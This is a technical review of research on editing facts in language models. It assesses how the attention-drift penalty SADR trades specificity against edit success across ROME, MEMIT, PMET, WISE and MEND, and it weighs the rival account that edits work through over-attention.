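The chosen values of $\gamma$ differ by a factor of 40. If the other models are as insensitive to $\gamma$ as GPT-J, these differences are mostly noise in the tuning, but the test on GPT-J can't establish whether they are.

The original methods take 20 steps, while ten of the fifteen settings with SADR take 80. Wang and colleagues say the search takes longer to converge when it has to avoid large attention drift. The relative size of the terms in the objective suggests why. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the layer in the worked example adds only about 0.004. GPT-J has about 22 layers above the edited one, and if all of them were similar, they would add about 0.1. The term that rewards the new object is around 5 when the object's probability is below 1%, as it typically is in the unedited model, and falls to 0.1 only when the probability reaches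 about 90%. So the early steps mostly make "New York" more probable, much as in ordinary ROME. The penalty has a substantial effect only later, when it can favour vectors that keep the high probability with less attention.

Because the penalty's weight is small, SADR can also restrict attention less than blocking the gradient does. When a fact is hard to install by altering content alone, the edit can still draw extra attention if the gain in the new object's probability outweighs the penalty.

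The longer search itself probably does not account for the better specificity. In a separate comparison on GPT-J, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary ROME with between 7 and 120 steps. Varying the number of steps gave a worse trade-off between edit success and specificity than varying $\gamma$ in SADR.

SADR adds a modest amount of computation per step because it compares attention weights and calculates the divergences. This raised the time per edit on GPT-J from 7.80 to 9.65 seconds on one A100 GPU, which Wang and colleagues attribute to slow loops in their code. The 24% increase is too small to include four times as many search steps, so the two figures probably come from runs of equal length. If 9.65 seconds is the time for 20 steps, 80 steps would take up to 39 seconds, which would be consistent with their statement elsewhere that individual edits take about 20 to 80 seconds.

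Storing the attention weights takes little memory. Each prompt requires $L \times H \times S^2$ numbers, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $S$ the length of the prompt in tokens. For GPT-J and a 20-token prompt, this is about 180,000 numbers, compared with the model's 6 billion parameters. The penalty uses only the final token's row of each attention matrix, so an implementation that stored only those rows would need a twentieth as many numbers.

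### Applying the penalty to WISE and MEND

WISE and MEND do not search for a target vector in a separate step, so Wang and colleagues apply the penalty during each method's training instead.

For WISE, the penalty is added to the loss that trains the side memory. Gradient descent adjusts the side memory's parameters directly, whereas in ROME it adjusts a trial vector. The penalty discourages parameter values that make later heads attend too much to the subject by raising the loss for those values.

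For MEND, the penalty is added to the training loss of the hypernetwork, the second network that produces the weight changes. The hypernetwork has to learn a general way to produce weight changes that cause little drift, so editing a new fact afterwards requires no further penalty. With ROME, the penalty has to be computed again for every edit.

Specificity improved for both WISE and MEND on GPT-J, though it stayed far below that of the unedited model. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on how ROME computes a weight change. It is weaker evidence that drift causes their failures, because Wang and colleagues did not repeat their patching experiments on WISE and MEND.

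### Other ways to constrain attention

The later methods most similar to SADR come from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget selected information. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) introduces Attention Shifting, which also uses a KL divergence between attention distributions. It takes the original model's attention weights, lowers those on tokens that carry the facts to be forgotten, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if only one token's weight is lowered, from 0.40 to 0.20, rescaling raises it to 0.25. Training then moves the model's attention towards these new weights by changing only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters.

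Both methods penalise distance from a target attention pattern. SADR uses the original attention weights as its target and applies the penalty only to heads above the threshold. Attention Shifting sets its target below the original weights to stop the model from using the content of those tokens. In an edit, such a target would probably suppress the new fact along with the leak. Attention Shifting's adapters also remain part of the model, whereas SADR's only lasting effect is a different $v^*$.

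*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) changes attention more bluntly by raising the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the head converts them into weights. A higher temperature makes the weights more even. If "Tower" has a score of 2 and three other tokens have 0, its weight is 0.71 at the normal temperature and 0.48 at twice that. In the experiments, smoothing attention in consecutive early layers made the model much more uncertain about factual tokens and much worse at predicting them, but affected function words far less.

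Smoothing would lower the excessive attention weight on an edited subject, but it would also flatten every other sharp attention pattern, including those the model needs to recall the tower's colour or the Louvre's location. The comparison is loose because the experiment concerns early layers, while edits mainly cause problems in later ones. The experiment is still consistent with the finding that restricting all heads works less well than restricting a few.

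Like SADR, *Causal Path Alignment* changes the search for the target vector, but it doesn't restrict the attention weights. Liu and colleagues first optimise a vector at the last token of the relation, in a layer above the edit, until the model gives the new object. Then they look for an MLP output at the subject that reproduces this vector when the model runs normally. In GPT-J, the edit is in layer 6 and the vector to be reproduced is in layer 11. Attention heads between those layers have to carry the edit from the subject to the relation. The objective specifies the result they should produce, but doesn't limit how strongly they attend to the subject.

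Attention heads can also be restricted after the edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studies superficial editing, in which an apparently successful edit fails and the original answer comes back. Certain heads in later layers brought information about the original answer to the final token. Setting the output of those heads to zero lowered the original answer's probability and raised the new object's, which partly repaired the edit. This addresses nearly the opposite problem to specificity failure, in which the new object appears too often. Zeroing a head's output removes the effect of both its attention weights and the content it carries, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

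Holmov and colleagues worked on the edited MLP weights instead. They found a mask that switches off part of those weights and removes the excess attention contributions in later layers, but it also reverses most of the edits. The same may not happen with SADR, which applies a penalty during the search for the edit rather than a mask afterwards, so gradient descent can make up for lost attention by changing the content at the subject.

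## How much specificity does the restriction recover, and at what cost?

SADR raised both the Relation Score and the Distract Neighborhood Score in all fifteen combinations of model and locate-then-edit method that Wang and colleagues tested on their main data. None of those scores returned to the level of the unedited model. To see how far they got, one can calculate the share of the lost score that SADR regains:

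$$\text{share regained} = \frac{S_{\text{SADR}} - S_{\text{edit}}}{S_{\text{no edit}} - S_{\text{edit}}}$$

On GPT-J, for example, a ROME edit lowers the score on the Relation task by 67.79 points, and SADR recovers 15.81 of them, or 23%. The table gives the results for ROME on all five models.

| | RS, no edit | RS, ROME | RS, with SADR | Regained | DNS, no edit | DNS, ROME | DNS, with SADR | Regained |
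|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.66 | 19.28 | 29.87 | 16% | 56.03 | 47.05 | 50.51 | 39% |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.73 | 11.94 | 27.75 | 23% | 61.99 | 30.42 | 49.35 | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.66 | 29.38 | 47.67 | 29% | 64.25 | 52.21 | 58.51 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.92 | 34.89 | 56.29 | 36% | 62.59 | 55.67 | 59.47 | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.76 | 15.11 | 34.89 | 29% | 58.34 | 8.84 | 34.95 | 53% |

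MEMIT and PMET vary more. Across all fifteen combinations, SADR regains between 11% and 41% of the lost Relation Score, and between 5% and 73% of the lost Distract Neighborhood Score. It regains the largest share on both tasks with MEMIT on Llama 2 13B, where the Relation Score rises from 15.89 to 48.23, but the model still fails more than half of the Relation prompts. Only ROME and PMET on the same model reach a Relation Score above 50.

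The gains are too large to be sampling noise. For the three models in the main comparison, Wang and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals with and without SADR don't overlap on either task for any method.

The paper's headline improvements sound much larger, at up to 130.9% on Relation and 295.8% on Distract Neighborhood, with a decrease of only 0.19% in edit success. All three numbers seem to come from ROME on GPT-NeoX. The two improvements are relative to the edited model's score, so they mostly reflect how low that score had fallen. On Distract Neighborhood, GPT-NeoX improves by about 295% and Llama 3 by 12%, yet both regain just over half of the performance they lost in the edit. Some relative gains on Relation also exceed the stated maximum of 130.9%, including 132% for ROME on GPT-J and more than 200% for MEMIT on Llama 2 13B.

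On Distract Neighborhood prompts, ROME lowers the true object's average probability in GPT-J from 13.81% to 10.45%, and SADR raises it to 14.16%, slightly above its value in the unedited model. The score is still almost 13 points below the unedited model's. Since the true object's probability has recovered on average, the remaining failures must be mostly prompts on which the new object is still too probable.

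### Why Relation prompts recover less

Wang and colleagues suggest that the Relation task recovers less because an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the side effects of other editing methods. It argues that directly manipulating a subject's representation can easily damage unrelated facts entangled with it. Its method, DiKE, tries to separate the knowledge to be edited from the rest, and the paper reports up to 8.3% better results on a test of unrelated facts about the subject. This supports the view that edits obscure unrelated facts more than the view that edits erase them.

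In the patching experiment on GPT-J, restoring the original attention weights raised the true object's probability on Relation prompts several times over, which is a reason to doubt that lost knowledge is the main obstacle. SADR raises that probability from 3.29% to 5.85%, a gain of 78%. On Distract Neighborhood prompts the two interventions are much closer, with gains of 28.6% from patching and 35.5% from SADR. Correcting attention therefore seems able to recover more on Relation prompts than SADR does.

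A likelier reason for much of the gap is that SADR computes its penalty only on the edit prompt, so the restriction may not fully carry over to questions about other attributes.

### What happens to the new fact

The restriction reduces edit success only slightly. In twelve of the fifteen combinations, the Efficacy Score changes by 0.3 points or less. The largest drop is 2.5 points, with MEMIT on GPT-NeoX.

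Performance drops more on rewordings of the edited prompt. The table shows four measures for ROME, each without and then with SADR. The third is the average probability of the new object on reworded prompts. The fourth is accuracy on questions that require the model to reason from the new fact, such as naming the country the Eiffel Tower would now be in.

| | Efficacy Score | Paraphrase Score | New object on paraphrases (%) | Reasoning score |
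|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 93.92 → 93.68 | 91.24 → 89.81 | 51.84 → 40.61 | 50.99 → 51.63 |
| GPT-J 6B | 99.88 → 99.76 | 99.58 → 96.36 | 76.93 → 53.73 | 52.39 → 50.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.88 → 99.82 | 99.52 → 96.90 | 64.06 → 47.03 | 60.35 → 59.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.76 → 99.76 | 97.14 → 94.16 | 64.23 → 53.38 | 54.72 → 51.63 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 99.94 → 99.76 | 98.75 → 96.13 | 74.68 → 59.12 | 56.74 → 53.80 |

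Wang and colleagues write that SADR reduces edit success and generalisation by less than 3%. This is nearly right for the scores. The Paraphrase Score on GPT-J falls by 3.2 points with ROME and 3.6 with PMET, and the other drops in the main comparison are below 3 points.

The Paraphrase Score hardly changes, but it only measures whether the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. On reworded prompts, the new object's average probability falls by 23 points on GPT-J, from 77% to 54%, and by 11 to 17 points on the other four models. The edited model is therefore noticeably less likely to give the new answer to a reworded question. With MEMIT and PMET, the new object's probability can also fall on the edited prompt itself, from 91% to 81% with PMET on GPT-J and from 95% to 81% with MEMIT on GPT-NeoX.

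One of the published samples shows how an edit can fail when the prompt is reworded. Wang and colleagues edited GPT-J to change the book designer Irma Boom's language from Dutch to French, then had it continue "Irma Boom's mother tongue is". The model edited with ordinary ROME wrote "English". With SADR, it wrote "Spanish" before mentioning French as her "father tongue".

SADR preserves the reasoning score better. Unedited GPT-J already scores 33.09, so the ROME edit adds about 19 points, and SADR removes 2 of them. On Llama 2 13B, it removes 3 of the 28 points gained from editing. In six of the fifteen combinations, the score rises with SADR. The two losses are modest, at around a tenth of the benefit, and suggest that the model can still use the new fact when the question is indirect.

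Wang and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that stable edits matter more than near-perfect generalisation. They also argue that the old scores make ordinary methods look better than they are, because a model that recognised the subject and always produced the new object, regardless of the relation, would get full marks for both edit success and generalisation.

This is a good argument, and it implies that some of the probability lost on paraphrases was never evidence of a well-made edit, though how much is unclear. After an ordinary ROME edit to GPT-J, the new object has a probability of 77% on paraphrases and 48% on Relation prompts. SADR lowers the probability on paraphrases by 23 points. If it lowers the probability on Relation prompts by more than that, the model has become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Wang and colleagues don't report the new object's probability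 on Relation prompts with SADR, which would show whether this happened.

A single summary score can't establish how much specificity the restriction recovers and at what cost. With the restriction, the harmonic mean of five scores rises from 33.56 to 57.74 for ROME on GPT-J. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its lowest entries, here the Relation and Distract Neighborhood Scores, and this one includes the Paraphrase Score but not the underlying probability.

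The lower probabilities may be less of a problem than they seem. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) finds that edited models give the new object disproportionately high probabilities, and that this hinders the use of the new fact in complex questions. If this is right, 77% is not necessarily the figure to aim for.

### Would a weaker edit do just as well?

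Since weaker edits leak less, SADR might be no more than a roundabout way of weakening ROME. Wang and colleagues checked this on GPT-J with 500 randomly chosen facts. They varied ROME's own settings and plotted edit success against specificity for each:

- the number of optimisation steps, from 7 to 120 (normally 20)
- the learning rate, from 0.05 to 0.4 (normally 0.5)
- the weight $\omega$ of the KL term that guards against essence drift, from 0.1 to 5 (normally 0.0625)

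They then did the same for SADR with different values of $\gamma$. They used average probabilities for these curves because the scores change too little across settings. SADR gave higher specificity at a given level of edit success. Even a KL term up to 80 times its usual strength did not match SADR, which makes sense because that term protects only the continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a".

The comparison covers one model and one method, and it averages over the specificity tasks. A comparison between editors is less favourable to SADR on Relation prompts. On GPT-J, PMET without any attention penalty gives the new object an average probability of 54.75% on paraphrases and has a Relation Score of 27.68, while ROME with SADR has 53.73% and 27.75. Changing the editor therefore achieves about the same Relation Score as adding SADR to ROME, with about the same loss of paraphrase probability. ROME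 with SADR still does better on Distract Neighborhood, where it scores 49.35 against 39.79 for PMET, and on the edited prompt, where it gives the new object a probability of 99% against 91%.

On Relation prompts, the best method without SADR comes within about a point of ROME with SADR on TinyLlama and GPT-NeoX. ROME with SADR beats the best method without SADR by 18 points on Llama 3 8B and 13 points on Llama 2 13B. These results suggest that SADR does more than weaken the edit, but its advantage on Relation prompts depends a good deal on the model.

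### Other editors and other data

Wang and colleagues also tested the penalty with WISE and MEND, again on GPT-J.

| | ES | PS | NS | RS | DNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20.86 | 17.70 | 82.43 | 79.73 | 61.99 |
| WISE | 100.00 | 38.60 | 67.12 | 25.24 | 5.87 |
| WISE with penalty | 100.00 | 35.40 | 71.22 | 36.44 | 12.73 |
| MEND | 98.70 | 92.30 | 11.80 | 24.46 | 5.40 |
| MEND with penalty | 95.60 | 92.80 | 11.90 | 39.73 | 7.38 |

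The restriction recovers 21% of the loss in Relation Score for WISE and 28% for MEND, about as much as it does for ROME. On Distract Neighborhood, it recovers only 12% and 4%. The low figure for MEND is not surprising, because MEND fails almost as badly on ordinary neighbourhood prompts, where attention to the edited subject can't be the cause.

MEMIT and PMET regain similarly small amounts on GPT-NeoX, 5% and 8% on Distract Neighborhood. A low starting score can't fully explain this, because ROME starts at 8.84 on the same model and regains 53%. The tuned penalties may have been too weak, since the $\gamma$ values for MEMIT and PMET on this model are among the smallest in the study. Stronger penalties might have reduced edit success too much, as MEMIT on GPT-NeoX already has the largest drop.

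The results on larger and different datasets agree with the main ones. On all 21,919 CounterFact records, SADR raises the Distract Neighborhood Score of ROME-edited GPT-J from 29.44 to 48.62, recovering 58% of the loss caused by the edit, while the Paraphrase Score falls from 99.29 to 96.36. That dataset has no Relation prompts. On 2,532 records from zsRE, a set of question-and-answer pairs, and from recent Wikipedia facts, SADR raises the Relation Score from 18.81 to 34.59, recovering 32% of the loss. The Distract Neighborhood Score ends at 36.81, slightly above the unedited model's 35.42, but the edit had lowered it by less than four points.

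### The quality of the text

Edits can also make a model write worse. Wang and colleagues measure fluency by the entropy of two- and three-word sequences in text about the edited subject. This entropy drops when a model repeats itself. GPT-NeoX scores 619 before editing, 580 after a ROME edit, and 620 after a ROME edit with SADR. PMET lowers the score further, to 510, and adding SADR raises it only to 590.

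The penalty also helps with commonsense questions when the edited sentence precedes them. On GPT-NeoX, accuracy rises from 72.77 to 75.92 for ROME and from 64.72 to 71.57 for PMET, compared with 76.46 for the unedited model.

SADR does much less for the model's general command of language, measured here by perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better). ROME edits raise GPT-NeoX's average perplexity from 41.75 to 66.77, and SADR lowers it only to 66.72. GPT-J's average rises from 44.12 to 68.02 and falls to 63.85 with SADR. Llama 3 recovers better, rising from 43.07 to 52.79 and falling to 46.31. Averages like these can depend on a few edits that break the model badly. Text that never mentions the edited subject gives the later heads no mention of it to attend to, so restricting that attention has little to repair.

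Human judges preferred the text from SADR by a moderate margin. Nine annotators compared continuations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B edited with and without the penalty, with 20 pairs for each combination of method and model. The table shows how often they preferred SADR, preferred the ordinary edit or called a tie.

| SADR against | Specificity: win / loss / tie (%) | Edit success: win / loss / tie (%) | Fluency: win / loss / tie (%) |
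|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 28 / 18 / 54 | 26 / 20 / 54 | 52 / 33 / 16 |
| MEMIT | 37 / 25 / 38 | 22 / 12 / 66 | 48 / 35 / 17 |
| PMET | 38 / 32 / 31 | 35 / 39 / 26 | 50 / 28 / 22 |

The annotators agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.64 to 0.77. But all nine judged the same 40 pairs, so their 360 judgments are not independent. The advantage over ROME on specificity, about 11 percentage points, amounts to roughly four pairs, and the advantage over PMET to two or three. The annotators also judged continuations of the edited statement, not of Relation or Distract Neighborhood prompts. Their judgments are therefore better evidence about the quality of the writing, where SADR's lead is widest, than about the specificity failure SADR is meant to fix.

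### Replication and settings not yet tested

Wang and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2025 and released their code and data. As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of SADR and no direct comparison with newer editors. Other methods from the same period have had more scrutiny. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Ananth K S and Hariharan, 2026) re-examined AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that should leave stored knowledge unchanged. A replication of SADR would also help check the MEMIT results for GPT-J, which appear to contain a copying error.

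All the results are for one edit at a time. Wang and colleagues leave batch editing, in which many facts change at once, and sequential editing, in which edits accumulate, to future work. They also tested only transformers. SADR in its present form could not be applied to architectures such as Mamba, which have no attention weights to restrict.

The restriction looks easier to extend to batches of edits. MEMIT searches for each fact's target vector separately, so the penalty can stay as it is. The next step could cause problems, because a single weight change must encode all the facts and reproduces each target vector only approximately. Even if a target vector kept attention under the threshold during the search, its approximation might not.

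Sequential editing is harder because the penalty's thresholds must come from a reference model. If each edit takes its thresholds from the current model, drift from earlier edits becomes part of the baseline, and the thresholds can rise from one edit to the next. Keeping the original model's thresholds would avoid this, but some heads might then exceed them before the search begins, and the penalty would counteract earlier edits. Liu and colleagues avoided sequential editing in their study of specificity metrics for a related reason. Each edit shifts the keys of the knowledge that the next edit is supposed to preserve, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

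Success with a few edits also doesn't reliably predict success with many. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares sequential editors, including SimIE, which adjusts each update to protect earlier edits. Over long sequences, that protection tended to make the model lose the current edit. SADR lowers the new object's probability on reworded prompts even after a single edit, and nobody has measured whether that loss grows as edits accumulate.

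## Is over-attention a side effect or the way the edit works?

Wang and colleagues treat the extra attention to an edited subject as a side effect that can be reduced without losing the edit. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edit works through this attention. On their account, the rewritten MLP adds an amplified signal at the edited layer, later layers attend to that signal disproportionately, and the original fact stays in the weights but no longer affects the answer. If they are right, a penalty on over-attention works against the edit, and ROME and MEMIT can only suppress facts, not replace them.

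### One mask for thousands of edits

Their main evidence comes from a binary mask $K$, which holds a 0 or a 1 for every entry of the edited weight matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives $\hat W \odot K$. A 1 leaves the weight as it is after the edit, and a 0 sets it to zero. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits at once, each with its own edited matrix, and repeated this for GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. In simplified form, the training problem is

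$$\min_K \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)} \ge 3, \quad \text{share of weights pruned} \le 10\%$$

where $o$ is the original object and $o^*$ the new one. The first condition asks for an original object about 20 times as probable as the new one. Penalties enforce both conditions, so a mask can overshoot the 10%.

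If every edit depended on different weights, a mask trained on some facts would have little effect on others. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the mask on 1,700 unseen edits with the same ten relations. They count an edit as reversed if the masked model assigns the original object a higher probability than the new one. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch, trained a mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

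| | Weights pruned in the layer | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, unseen edits | Same top answer as original model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

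Without the mask, the original object ranked higher than the false one in fewer than 2% of the ROME edits. The 82% for GPT-2 XL may be close to the maximum, because even unedited models sometimes rank the false object higher. In Wang and colleagues' small gradient-blocking experiment, unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the original object higher for about 84% of the facts.

The mask also repaired some of the general damage that ROME does to GPT-2 XL. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after editing and fell to 25.7 with the mask. In the worst case, an edit raised perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55.

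On 1,000 edits from ten relations not used in the training, the ROME mask reversed 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. The Llama figure is not far above what chance might produce. CounterFact pairs objects of the same type, such as two languages or two cities, so a model that had lost both the edit and the original fact might still prefer the original object about half the time.

The results for GPT-2 XL are hard to explain unless ROME edits have something in common, though they needn't have everything in common. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to reverse chosen edits while keeping the others. It decomposes the edited weights into separate directions, called singular vectors, and learns how much to shrink each one. To the extent that this works, edits also have parts of their own that an editor can remove separately.

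### Is the original fact still in the model?

A mask with the same zeros for every edit can't contain the answers to 1,700 unseen questions, so when the original answer returns, the model must still hold it somewhere. This is the best-supported part of the argument, and it agrees with an earlier suggestion by Yao and colleagues that edits add signals to a model's existing circuits and may leave the stored fact unchanged.

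*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) adds evidence from MEMENTO, a method that changes only the prompt and leaves the edited weights as they are. Across three models and five editing techniques, the version with continuous prompts recovered 80% of held-out edited facts, a relative improvement of almost 10% over the shared mask. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* had already found that, after some prompts, certain later attention heads bring back the original answer.

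None of this requires over-attention. ROME rewrites only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers, and a fact that the model can assemble from several layers would survive that edit regardless of what the later attention heads do. The measures also don't establish that the fact has returned. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original object an average probability of only 4.5%, so its top answer must often have been another word. When the masked model restores that top answer, it returns to its old behaviour, which may not have included stating the fact.

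### What the attention contributions show

To find out how edits suppress the original fact, Holmov and colleagues split the new object's score into the contributions of each MLP and attention layer in GPT-2 XL and Llama, averaging over 1,000 samples. The attention figures are contributions to the score, not attention weights.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer adds 4.55 points to the new object's score, compared with 0.13 points for the original object in the unedited model. Attention contributions then jump in the layers after the edit. In Llama, the edited layer adds little, but attention contributions rise sharply much later, in layers 19 to 21. Contributions from later MLPs look broadly similar for edited and original facts in both models, except for a spike in Llama's layers 20 to 22. The mask shrinks or removes both the attention spikes and this MLP spike. MEMIT makes smaller changes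 in each layer but produces similar attention spikes.

From this Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits hijack attention, and that the mask works by eliminating over-attention. The measurements don't establish either claim.

Holmov and colleagues write that later layers "attend disproportionately to the edited signal". This is a claim about attention weights, but they don't report any. A signal 35 times the normal size at the edited layer would produce large attention contributions even if no head's attention weights changed.

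The mask's effect is no better a test. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes the spike at the edited layer, which comes before the attention spikes and feeds them. If the heads receive less of the signal, their contributions must fall, whether over-attention is the mechanism of the edit, a side effect, or absent. A mask would be informative if it reduced only the later attention weights and left the signal at the edited layer intact, but a mask on the MLP's weights can't be relied on to do that.

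Holmov and colleagues also don't specify the token at which they measured the contributions. The jump at the edited layer suggests they used the subject's last token, where the edited key occurs. But the attention spikes would support their account only if they occurred at the prompt's final token, where the model produces its answer. Their average probability for the new object in Llama after a ROME edit is only 0.02%, while Wang and colleagues measured 98% in the larger Llama 3 8B. The edits clearly took effect, because the edited model's top answer almost never matched the original one. Perhaps Holmov and colleagues measured the probability of the wrong token, such as a version of the object without its leading space. If so, their layer-by-layer results for Llama may have the same flaw.

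### Could extra attention suppress the old fact?

The proposed mechanism also has a problem, because heads that only attended more to "Tower" would carry over more of everything there, including "Paris". Higher attention weights can therefore raise "New York" relative to "Paris" only if the content at "Tower" has also changed.

The changed content might even be enough by itself, because the model rescales vectors before each attention layer. Suppose the original vector at "Tower" has length 10, and the edit adds a change of length 30 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6$, so after rescaling, the original content is about 32% as strong as before. Subtracting the change would still recover the original vector, but at unchanged attention weights, the heads now carry about a third as much of "Paris" and a great deal of "New York".

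That suppresses the old fact without erasing it, as Holmov and colleagues describe, but does so by diluting the content. It would also fit their mask's success, since the mask would restore the old fact by shrinking the signal that outweighs it. The numbers here are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the suppression comes from dilution and how much from attention weights.

### What the mask takes away

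The mask sets weights to zero instead of restoring their earlier values, so it removes what those weights did before the edit as well as the edit's changes to them. Only 18% of the pruned weights are among ROME's large updates, and the size of the change at the pruned positions is about a tenth of the overall figure in GPT-2 XL (1.85 against 18.47) and about a seventh in Llama (0.57 against 3.91).

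The pruning is concentrated in a few of the layer's output dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes 75% of the weights that feed one of the 1,600 dimensions, while most dimensions keep over 90%. An edit changes how activation in that dimension develops through the later layers, and the mask restores the usual pattern.

MEMIT divides an edit roughly equally among five layers of GPT-2 XL, and the residual stream keeps what the first four have written. A mask on the last layer alone still reverses 74% of unseen edits, although removing that layer's share should leave most of the edit in place. The mask may counteract the earlier layers' signal, or an edit may fail as soon as it loses a fifth of its strength. In the first case, the shared weights would be a convenient place to counteract edits, but not necessarily where edits take effect.

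Restoring the pre-edit values at the masked positions would help decide between these readings. If that reversed as many edits as zeroing does, the mask would contain changes that edits depend on. Holmov and colleagues compared zeroing with restoring for simpler pruning rules, and zeroing worked far better for one that removes the largest weights. They report no such comparison for the learned mask.

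In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new ROME edits. Edit success fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that ROME can't get around the blocked weights, and argue from this that the mechanism is necessary.

However, ROME's search for the target vector bypasses the MLP's weights at the subject's last token, so the mask doesn't restrict the search there. The mask probably interferes later, when ROME writes the result into the matrix. The layer then outputs $(\hat W \odot K)\,k^*$ instead of $\hat W k^* = v^*$. If the layer doesn't output the target vector, the edit will often fail regardless of what the later heads do. Holmov and colleagues don't report a control that switches off an equally large set of other weights in the same layer. "Necessary" is also too strong a word, even for the weights, because 38% of edits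 still succeed.

### The same pattern when no weights change

*The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, with about 50 of each per method. It covers ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which changes no weights and states the new fact in the prompt, here after 16 worked examples. For each layer, the study measures how far the output $c$ of the attention heads or the MLP changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ at the final token:

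$$C(y) = \log P(y \mid h + c) - \log P(y \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the final token's vector just before that output is added. The effect of the edit is the difference in $C$ between the edited and the unedited model. This is again a measure of attention contributions.

All four methods gave similar results. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new object, while attention and MLPs both suppressed the original one. MLPs hardly promoted the new object in GPT-2 XL and helped modestly in Llama. Their role in suppression seems hard to reconcile with the claim by Holmov and colleagues that later MLPs still process the original fact much as before. However, the two studies used different measures, and averaging over layers can hide differences between layers.

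The measure may overstate the effect of whichever component acts first. If an answer has a probability of 1%, adding 2 points to its score raises the log-probability by about 1.9. If earlier layers have already raised the probability to 87%, the same 2 points add only 0.12. A late MLP could therefore raise the new object's score as much as an earlier attention layer does, yet be credited with a sixteenth of the effect.

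In-context editing is the most instructive of the four because it alters no MLP and uses no target vector. The new object is in the prompt, where a head can copy it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied such copying in GPT-2, using prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. The few heads that did most to promote the false answer attended to that answer's token in the prompt, and the heads that did most to support the true answer attended mainly to the same token. Two heads with similar attention weights can therefore have opposite effects on the answer, depending on what they do with the content.

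*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, 2025) reproduced the main results, including the dominance of attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the effect was much less concentrated in particular heads. The false answer's score also fell markedly when the prompt no longer repeated the false statement word for word. Yao and colleagues also found that examples in a prompt activate heads that attend to those examples. For questions about comparative adjectives, disabling these heads lowered GPT-2's performance from 62% to 33%, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 58%.

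In-context editing and ROME both promote the new object through later attention. The information starts in different places, but in both cases it starts at an earlier token, so attention has to carry it to the final one, as it usually does in unedited models. Nearly any successful edit should therefore show a strong attention contribution to the new object, so this contribution is poor evidence that ROME and MEMIT succeed by an abnormal form of attention.

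The pattern also does not predict how an edit will affect other facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports how often edits preserve other facts about the edited subject (on 120 edits from RippleEdits) and unrelated facts (on 120 from CounterFact).

| | GPT-2 XL, same subject | GPT-2 XL, unrelated facts | Llama 2 7B, same subject | Llama 2 7B, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
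| MEMIT | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| In-context editing | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

In Llama, in-context editing does much better than ROME on the edited subject's other attributes but much worse on unrelated facts. The failure on unrelated facts is similar to the Distract Neighborhood failure, presumably because the new fact precedes every question in the prompt. If the same attribution pattern accompanies such different failures, they must be caused by something the pattern doesn't capture, such as where the heads attend on prompts outside the edit.

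In one causal test, the study installs facts by steering (changing a model's activations as it runs) and compares the effects of steering different components. Steering the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer in 98% of cases, while steering the MLP outputs in the same layers did so in 3%. In Llama 2 7B the figures were 94% and 0%. This supports the view that what attention passes to the final token is important. But steering changes that content directly and doesn't require any head to attend more to the subject, so the result is evidence against the idea that edits can succeed only through over-attention.

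### The attention an edit needs and the excess

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different measurements as the same. Holmov and colleagues measured attention contributions on prompts where the model should give the new object, while Wang and colleagues measured attention weights on prompts where it should not. An edit can depend on attention to produce the new object on the first kind of prompt and still cause higher attention weights than necessary on the second.

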